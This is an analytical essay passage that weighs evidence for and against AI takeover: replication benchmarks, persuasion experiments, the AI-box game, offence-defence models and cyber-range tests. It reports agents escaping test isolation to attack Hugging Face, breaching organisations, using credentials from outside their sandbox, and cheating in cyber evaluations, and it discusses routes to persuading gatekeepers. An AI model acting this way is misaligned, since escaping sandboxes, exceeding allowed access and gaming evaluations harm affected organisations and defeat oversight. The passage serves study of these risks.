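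Continued failures in field trials would be less direct evidence against the claim that AI could overpower humanity. An AI that had defeated people would have to run power stations, factories and supply lines for years without them. If agents still needed rescuing from bad deals and forgotten orders, the several hundred million AI copies Karnofsky describes would lack a competent manager. But an AI could do a great deal of harm before it had to run anything, and that would take different skills.

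### Replication under controlled conditions

Autonomous replication is the most important of them. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, breaks it down into obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining money and computing power, copying the model to another machine, and keeping the copy running. Its 20 groups of tasks test parts of these skills in simulated or closed settings. The best model of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups, or nine if only the hardest version of each task counts. It had trouble passing the identity checks that companies use and setting up copies that would last.

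The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) puts the success rate on its replication tests at under 5% in 2023 and over 60% two years later. It also judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions at that time. Those statements are compatible, because an agent that copies itself has to get every stage right. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four

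0.6⁴ = 13%

of the time. Outside a laboratory there would also be people trying to stop it. On the other hand, an agent with 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.87²⁰, or 94%. A great deal depends on whether a failed attempt costs the agent anything, and that depends on whether someone notices.

The replication crux in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, which has a deadline of the end of 2030, also requires that models could evade deactivation in the wild. The AI Security Institute's simulated tests come close to the crux's other requirements but do not cover evasion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used evidence from inside AI companies and concluded that their agents could plausibly begin to operate without permission but could not have kept doing so against serious countermeasures. METR tentatively planned a similar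 exercise for late 2026, but no second edition seems to have appeared by the end of November. Its October assessment of Anthropic measured how much AI speeds up research, not whether agents could operate without permission.

Nobody has answered the crux with a "yes", but a "yes" is much closer than the median sceptic expected in 2023. Someone who gave it a 1% chance then, and who thinks the progress since is ten times as likely if a "yes" is coming as if it isn't, should now give it about 9%. That would barely change the sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because they said that even a definite "yes" would raise it only to 1%.

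### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026 agents also broke into real organisations without being asked to. The largest case began during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that were supposed to be isolated attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them.

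Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, after the attack had ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them. OpenAI later paused part of its training of new models for two weeks.

Other incidents were smaller, and some took longer to come to light. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, and an OpenAI agent in training got round the limits on its internet access and consulted another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused most work that let its most capable models use tools.

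These agents did badly at the kind of judgment a shopkeeper needs but still broke into systems that professionals had tried to secure. Both results are possible because a client rejects a project if one important part is wrong, while an attacker needs only one way in. An agent with a 97% chance of getting each of 20 parts right would satisfy the client 54% of the time. If 700 agents each had a 1% chance of finding a way in, and their chances were independent, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but large numbers of agents still help an attacker far more than they help a freelancer.

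Clients and employers want a useful agent to succeed and give it files, money and second chances, whereas a harmful agent works against people who will remove it once they find it. Its early success therefore depends partly on whether those people are looking for it. Failed attempts at harm are also harder to count, because the number of freelance projects an agent failed is public, but nobody publishes the number of break-ins that agents tried and abandoned.

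The number of incidents also depends on models' inclinations as well as their abilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in which Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and gave them over 1,800 problems, most of which could not be solved from inside it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the problems, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 is the most skilled of the three at finding security flaws, so the drop does not reflect a loss of ability. It may partly reflect wariness, since Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Few incidents in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that agents could not break out.

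The July incident matters to the takeover premise mainly because hundreds of agents worked together on something their makers had not asked for. It is the first large case that bears on S.K.'s claim that AI systems would be much better than people at communicating and agreeing on a plan. It gives that claim some support, although about 500 of the agents did not join in and the plan lasted only days. The incident also fits Barnett and colleagues' expectation that AI's power will grow gradually, with small victories first and time for people to respond. A proponent who expects a sharp threshold would have predicted fewer such victories at this stage.

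No agent in these incidents is known to have successfully resisted its developer's attempts to stop it, and it is not clear that any agent tried. The premise that AI could overpower humanity depends on that ability. Researchers could measure it by having a security team of stated size hunt a group of agents across a closed network and recording how long the agents last. They could repeat the test with each generation of models. Unlike the replication crux, this test would specify the opposition the agents face.

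## Controlled experiments on persuasion

An AI that tried to seize control would need people's help at first, because people run the power stations and hold the passwords. In many takeover scenarios, it persuades some people to give it money or access and persuades others not to stop it. Persuasion is one of the easiest takeover skills to measure, because an experiment needs only volunteers and a chat window.

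Typically, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI that argues for it, and rate it again. The persuasive effect is the difference in points between these participants and a control group that didn't have this conversation.

Such experiments could reveal limits on AI persuasion. Its effects might stop growing as developers build larger models and train them further. They might fade within weeks, so that an AI would have to keep persuading the same people. They might vanish when people aren't paid to listen. Or the best AI might do no better than a skilled human, and no human has ever gained control of the whole world through persuasion. By mid-2025 there was some evidence for most of these limits.

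### Larger models and better training

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) found early signs of a ceiling when it compared single written messages from language models of different sizes. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, then among the leading models, were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The paper concluded that an "imminent ceiling" might limit how much more persuasive larger models could become.

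A written message can't answer objections, though. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pre-training. One more point therefore takes

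10^(1/1.59) = 4.3

times as much computing power. At the recent growth rate of the largest training runs, size alone would add roughly one point a year. That is slow, but it isn't a ceiling.

How developers trained a model after that stage mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised a small free model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The technique added only 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained heavily.

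Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Telling it to listen sympathetically and draw out the person's own experiences, as human canvassers do, worked less well than simply asking it to be persuasive. Giving it personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results are evidence against scenarios in which an AI finds each person's psychological weak spot, at least when it knows only their age, politics and stated opinions. An AI that had read somebody's private messages for years might do better.

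Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining every advantage they tested would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more convincing.

### Against champions and canvassers

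In 2025, AI still seemed no better than people at persuasion. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran two experiments with 10,417 participants in total. In one, a chatbot moved opinions on immigration by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher moved them by 0.349. In the other, real campaign advertisements did slightly better than the chatbot. But the chatbots' instructions drew on a sympathetic canvassing method that Hackenburg and colleagues later found to work poorly for AI, which may partly explain why the chatbots did no better.

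In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested leading models against people much more thoroughly, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions on British policy issues compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved them.

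| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them trained for another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could easily be due to chance, and AI remained 4.1 points ahead. Hackenburg and colleagues scored human persuaders individually, and none of the 318 scores was above the AI average.

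The researchers then limited the AI to human message length and writing speed. Normally it answered in under a second with 294 words, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of under two points either way. The restriction also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants were very bad at noticing false claims.

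AI seems to have won by saying more rather than by finding better arguments, whereas a chess program beats the world champion by finding better moves. This is still a real advantage, similar to the one in Karnofsky's argument about copies. The result is good evidence that AI can exceed the best people at another kind of cognitive work, though only in text, and the canvassers were presumably more used to talking than typing.

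In a final experiment, 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers recruited from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence gap between them is more reliable, with a confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

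These results refute the claim that AI only matches skilled people at persuasion, at least in a chat window, but they don't show that AI's persuasiveness is growing quickly. AI's average effect in the first two studies was 13.9 points, below the 15.9 that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 for a chatbot fully optimized for persuasion. The comparison is loose because the issues and control groups differed. By contrast, METR's time horizons grew several-fold over roughly the same period.

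### How long the effects last

When people change their opinions after talking to an AI, the changes partly fade over time. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that 57% of the effect they measured remained after five weeks.

Beliefs in conspiracy theories are the main exception. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory each believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months" (quoted by Nieman Lab). This surprised many people because psychologists had thought such beliefs met emotional needs and so resisted evidence. According to *Just the Facts* (2026), the method worked about as well when the AI gave shorter replies or was told to inform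 people instead of persuading them. It worked much less well only when the AI could not use facts and arguments.

An AI seeking power would often need to convince people of something false. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work showing that chatbots can also talk people into conspiracy theories. But the truth may have an advantage over time, because people will keep meeting evidence that supports giving up a false belief and contradicts one they have just acquired.

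Changing political opinions is closer to what a takeover scenario needs. In a trial published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had an AI argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with more than 2,000 Americans before the 2024 election. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that they ran similar experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada, 2,100 in Poland, and 500 in Massachusetts, where voters were deciding whether to legalise psychedelic drugs. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the American candidates moved by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and that the effect in Massachusetts was more than ten points. It puts the effect of political advertising on how people vote at under one percentage point.

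The effects were therefore largest on a question few people had spent years arguing about, and smallest in an election where most had made up their minds. In News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, David Rand, one of the researchers, says that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a change in how they intended to vote. The trial did not measure how they actually voted. About a third of the American effect remained a month later.

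The longest follow-up comes from the contest with the debaters. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the same policy issues again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more likely to donate a new bonus to it than people who had not.

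The effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly, and a small part of it seems to last. If 60% of it vanished every month, only about a thousandth of a point would be left after ten months. Fading remains the best-supported limit on AI persuasion, but all of these experiments measured the lasting effect of only one or a few conversations. Nobody knows how talking to the same AI every day for a year would affect someone's opinions.

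### From opinions to acts

A takeover depends on what people do, and acting is harder than reporting a changed opinion in a survey. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to act, in experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition, which meant going to another website and giving their name and email address. It raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But when participants could click a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the cause, the AI increased the average by only 2.3 clicks, and that effect wasn't statistically significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded.

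Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, success at changing opinions had almost no correlation (0.05) with success at changing behaviour. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still worked. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with it and the behaviour of people who already agreed. If that pattern holds for larger acts, an AI would find it much easier to mobilise people who already share its goals than to get help from someone whose job is to stop it.

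Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has clearly outperformed trained people at persuasion, but the donations don't refute the prediction, because someone who gives 20 pence to a children's charity may be quite happy to have done it. An AI would refute it by getting people to hand over their savings more often than professional fraudsters do.

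Most participants in the political experiments were also paid to take part. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter with a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by ordinary methods. But they found that ordinary methods were much easier to expand, because few people will volunteer to discuss politics with a chatbot. Outside a survey, people can close the chat window or get angry, as one recipient of the AI Village's emails did.

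No experiment described here tested whether the effects hold outside surveys. Researchers could test this fairly easily, since campaigns reportedly already use AI to text with voters. They could randomly assign voters to an AI, a human volunteer or no contact, then check public records to see who voted.

### One person with a key

Some takeover scenarios require persuading only one person, such as an engineer who could copy a file or a guard who could open a door. An average shift of 13 points is weak evidence about this kind of persuasion, because it could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people changed their minds completely.

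The usual evidence is a game that Yudkowsky devised in 2002 to answer people who said that a dangerous AI could be locked in a computer with no link to the outside world except a text screen. He played the AI, and someone who believed in this plan played the gatekeeper. They talked privately online for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not agreed by then to let the AI out, Yudkowsky paid him $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Both players promised to reveal only the result, and Yudkowsky has refused to say how he won. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts his success rate at 50%. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, also claims to have won and calls it much easier than most people assume. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports another loss for the gatekeeper.

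If the reports are honest, they refute the claim that nobody who had resolved to say no could be talked out of it, since one counterexample is enough. The games also handicapped the AI side in some ways, because its player was only human, had a few hours, and could not offer real bribes or win by a trick.

The AI-box experiments can't show how often a real gatekeeper would give in. The gatekeepers risked only $10 or $20 and knew that nothing dangerous would get out. Because the conversations are secret, nobody can check whether the winning argument would work for a real AI. Some readers suspect that the person playing the AI argued that a win would make the public take AI risk more seriously. That might persuade a gatekeeper in a game, but a real AI couldn't use it. Nobody knows how many people lost as the AI and never wrote about it. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal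 evidence".

*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us* offers a useful comparison with prisons. Many prisoners are smarter than their guards and have years to talk to them, yet guards rarely let anyone go. A proponent can reply that no prisoner is as much smarter than a guard as a superintelligence would be. This is true, but experiments with role-players can't test it.

The rules also remove most of the safeguards that would protect a real institution. The gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI, must keep talking, and can't consult friends or a committee. If he asks to test something the AI has offered, such as a cure for cancer, the AI player decides the result. Yudkowsky chose these rules because he was testing a claim about one person's mind. He suggested versions with several gatekeepers but left others to try them.

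The number of gatekeepers matters a great deal. Suppose that each person an AI approaches agrees to help with probability *p*, reports the approach with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores it. Suppose too that the first report gets the AI shut down. Its chance of finding a helper before anyone reports it is

*p* / (*p* + *r*).

If 1% of people would help an AI and 20% would report it, an AI that approaches people one at a time has about a 5% chance of finding a helper before someone reports it. If it needs two helpers, its chance is the square of that, or about 0.2%. If it were three times as persuasive and won over 3% of people, its chance would be 13% when it needed one helper and 1.7% when it needed two. Approaching thousands of people doesn't help, because each approach also risks a report. On these assumptions, the success of a takeover plan depends less on how persuasive the AI is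 than on how many people would report it, which none of the experiments measured.

### Defences

Telling people that they are talking to a machine is the most obvious defence, and it seems to do little. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot call itself a human in some conversations and an AI in others, and the effects were the same. In *Just the Facts*, the AI was about as effective when people knew that it was trying to persuade them as when they did not. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI, which suggests that this perception makes them slightly less persuasive. However, the persuaders in these studies were harmless, and telling a guard that they are talking to an AI that wants to escape might have a much larger effect.

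Slowing the AI down worked much better. A gatekeeper who read no more than 50 words every 90 seconds would eliminate the AI's measured lead over coached debaters. The AI would still be as persuasive as a world champion. The limit would also make it nearly useless for ordinary work, so the rule is practical only for the few conversations in which somebody could give an AI more freedom.

If only a third of a persuasive effect remains after a month, requiring people to wait a month before acting on an AI's request would also remove much of the AI's influence, provided it couldn't keep talking to them in the meantime.

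LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that defend them against manipulative AI. If persuasion depends mostly on the number of claims, an adviser that supplies as many on the other side might cancel most of the effect. The trials here tested an AI arguing for one side against a human's own knowledge, so they don't show whether such an adviser would help. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could shift to the companies that build the models and decide which positions they will argue for. An adviser built on the same model as the persuader would be a weak defence if the two shared goals or blind spots.

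The strongest defence is probably a rule that no single person can waive, such as a lock that needs keys held by two people in different departments. It works against any persuader, and the calculation above shows how much it can reduce the chance of success. But people relax rules that slow them down, as the developers whom He and colleagues followed did with code review. Two people who approve requests without reading them offer little more protection than one. If an AI were useful enough, the organisation using it might drop the rule to get more work out of it, and the AI would never need to persuade anyone to break it.

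### The experiment that would hurt the premise most

A test that could seriously weaken the takeover premise would combine features that existing tests have only separately. Researchers would recruit several hundred people whose jobs involve guarding something, such as bank staff or system administrators. Each would agree to hold a code for a year, knowing that somebody might try to get it. They would lose a large bonus if they gave it up and earn a smaller one for reporting an attempt. Some would face an AI, and others would face professionals whom companies hire to test whether their staff can be talked into breaking security rules. The AI could take months, and its developers would train it on how often it gets codes, since success at changing opinions doesn't predict success at changing behaviour. In half of the cases, an attempt would succeed only if two people gave up their codes.

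The researchers would record how many people gave in and how many reported the approach, the two numbers in the formula above. They would then repeat the test with each new generation of models. If 300 people were approached and nobody gave in, the true rate would probably be below 1%.

The result most damaging to the takeover premise would be AI doing no better than the professionals for three generations in a row while its scores on opinion tests and in other fields kept rising. Someone who is 60% sure of the premise might give that result a 30% chance if the premise is true, because an AI could win by hacking or other means without persuading anyone, and a 70% chance if it is false. Their confidence would then fall to 0.18 / 0.46, or 39%. If AI pulled ahead instead, their confidence would rise to 0.42 / 0.54, or 78%. They would have less reason to change their mind if AI got many codes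 from single guards but almost none where it needed two guards.

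## Attack and defence in cybersecurity and biology

An AI that could not persuade people to help it might still break into the computers it needed, or threaten people with a disease. People would defend themselves, probably with their own AI. The takeover premise therefore depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a given investment achieves more in attack or in defence.

The claim that superhuman AI could overpower humanity would lose support if attackers succeeded less and less often as both sides moved to stronger models. One repelled attack is only weak evidence against it. The trend would count only if defenders kept their systems working, since anyone can stop intruders by disconnecting everything. The defenders also shouldn't have better AI than the attackers, because in a takeover they might have worse AI. Even if the defenders always won, superhuman AI could still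 be achievable, and an AI that is brilliant at defending networks would be evidence that it is.

Researchers measure attack far more often than defence. TakeOverBench, for instance, tracks nine dangerous abilities and no defensive ones.

### When both sides spend more

It is natural to expect that better AI for everyone would leave the balance where it was. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that it need not. Their model of hacking starts with a company whose software contains *N* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the company finds and fixes *D*. The chance that the company has already fixed any given flaw is *D*/*N*, so the attacker is left on average with

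*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

usable flaws. The table assumes 100 flaws in total. Its last column is for an attacker who makes twice the company's effort, though nobody can find more than 100.

| Flaws the company fixes | Usable flaws if the attacker finds as many | Usable flaws if the attacker finds twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 30 | 21 | 42 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 70 | 21 | 30 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
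| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When an attacker and a company both search only a little for security flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra effort on both sides helps the attacker. Once the company has fixed half of the flaws, more effort on both sides helps the company instead. By then, each doubling of the attacker's effort brings a smaller gain than the last.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can mass troops at the gaps in a thinly held border, until the defender has enough troops to hold all of it. The fortified Maginot Line did not cover France's border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and the German army exploited the gap in 1940. The pattern depends on the defender eventually being able to cover every point, which seems impossible in missile defence because the interceptors would get in each other's way. If each interceptor has a 90% chance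 of stopping its missile, one missile gets through on average when each side fires ten, and a hundred get through when each side fires 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later work.

AI that finds software flaws acts like extra effort by both attackers and defenders, so one model suggests that it will help attackers first and defenders later. If both sides use similar AI, they will also tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

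Two simplifications in the model matter a great deal when the opponent is superhuman. First, the model assumes that every flaw the company finds is fixed. If the company fixes only 90% of the flaws it finds before the attacker strikes, an attacker who finds all 100 can still use at least ten, however hard the company searches. Second, the model assumes that both sides search the same pool of flaws. If a stronger AI can recognise 20 more flaws that the company's tools can't detect, those 20 stay open however much the company spends.

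Tabarrok (2023) takes a more relaxed view in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, pointing out that the rate at which people die in conflicts shows no long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons. O'Keefe replies in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that the missing trend is interesting, but that conflict deaths do not measure the balance. The First World War supports O'Keefe's objection, since machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defenders and millions still died. Tabarrok's record is a reasonable starting point for predicting the effects of tools that both sides obtain, but it contains no case in which one side could think far better than the other.

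### Networks with nobody on guard

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in six of ten attempts. That version also took over a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

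These networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders or defensive software, and agents were not penalised for actions likely to trigger security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems on its own, but could not say how well it would do against good defences.

AISI's shorter hacking tasks have the same problem as METR's software tasks. In February AISI estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its previous estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and succeeded so often on the longest tasks that the test could no longer measure them properly. In July AISI reported finding models cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

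The newest range, Zero Energy, is much harder, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models took control of the target in every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

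Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range's machines ran automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to intrusions. It adds that AISI had turned off some Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and that the software lacked recent security updates. A set-up mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and AISI had disabled the safeguards that the models' public versions carry. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, says the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

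The jump from never to always bears on the disagreement between Barnett and colleagues, who expect AI's power to grow gradually, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a sharp line. An attacker has to get many steps right in a row. If an attack has 20 steps and the attacker's chance of success on each one rises from 80% to 99%, the chance of completing all 20 rises from about 1% to 82%. Gradual improvement in skill can therefore change outcomes abruptly, and a defender who watches only outcomes would get little warning. AISI's count of completed steps on The Last Ones gives more warning than its count of completed attacks.

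### Adding a defender

A few studies have tested AI attackers against AI defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) sent an AI attacker into several simulated networks, first alone and then against AI defenders that could change settings, watch for intruders and respond. The attacker achieved 41% to 100% of its objectives alone, depending on the network, and 0% to 55% against defenders. On a simulated military intelligence network, it captured all 16 machines when alone and none when a defender was present. On a simulated company network, it still captured some machines against a defender, but it captured 45% fewer and took about three times as long.

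These are the best results for defence so far, but the defenders had advantages. In the most effective setup, a single defender had full control of every machine from the start, and some of the contests lasted only an hour. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, whose own model was one of the defenders, and others work for a company that sells cyber ranges, so they have an interest in the outcome.

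That model, alias2-mini, provides the only evidence here on how a weaker defender does against a stronger attacker. It was almost useless as an attacker, capturing one of 27 targets on one network. As a defender, it did as well as the much larger Opus 4.6 on several networks. On the company network, it noticed the intruder ten times sooner than Opus 4.6 did but still failed, because it left the network's passwords unchanged and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as when nobody was defending.

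*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that whether AI defenders outperformed AI attackers depended on how a successful defence was defined. In contests between AI agents, defenders fixed the flaw 54.3% of the time, while attackers got in 28.3% of the time. When a defence counted only if the service stayed up, there was no significant difference between the two sides.

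Detecting an intruder seems to be harder for AI than securing a system beforehand. In April 2026 the security company Simbian gave 11 leading models realistic activity records and asked them to find evidence of an attack. None passed, and the best, Opus 4.6, found 46% of the evidence on average (Security Today, 2026). Simbian has a commercial reason to report that general-purpose models need help. Still, its result is consistent with the company network case above, where the defender found the intruder and then mishandled the response.

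Contests against live human attackers are rarer. In February 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in a competition in which teams guarded networks for eight hours while the organisers attacked them. Claude came 10th of 28, though the attackers went easier on it than on the human teams. Outside competitions, Hugging Face detected and contained July's attack by a swarm of agents before OpenAI contacted the company, according to SANS, a security training organisation.

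### Finding the flaws first

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender wins by finding and fixing nearly every flaw. AI has become good at finding them. In August 2025, in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in later tests by the security company XBOW, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it had access to the source code. Defenders always have their own source code and attackers often don't, so the gain with source code favours defence, except for software whose code is public.

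In July 2026 AISI had several models attack a copy of its own research platform, and each found a weakness worth fixing. The copy had the same alarms as the real platform. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the models' activity, and a more advanced one flagged some of it. An intruder of similar ability might therefore have gone unnoticed, but AISI found the weaknesses first and could fix them.

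Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them, and most defenders are far from having fixed everything. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours. Verizon, the telecommunications company, reported in 2025 that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the known and exploited flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, and that the median fix took 32 days. In the model above, an attacker who found all 100 flaws could still use 46 of them against a company with that record. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large British organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts.

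Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting who uses their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The head start ends when somebody releases an equally good open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Users can usually remove the safeguards from such a model, and nobody can recall it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best models from February 2026 on short hacking tasks. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got about as far as a model from November 2025. A full attempt at the range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the closed models it matched.

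If the same delay held, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps. How much a delay helps defenders depends on how fast they fix flaws. If they halve the number of unfixed flaws every month, 6% remain after a four-month delay, compared with 63% if halving takes six months.

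The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. These reports may include an attack that disrupted services at the Department for Work and Pensions that month, which the prime minister said appeared to have used AI. But IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the NCSC's view that the attackers exploited old weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new abilities. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. This looks like the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, in which attackers gain because defenders haven't yet closed known gaps. It is weak evidence about the later part, and some of the rise in reports may come from organisations looking harder for AI after the NCSC issued guidance on it.

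### Novices in a laboratory

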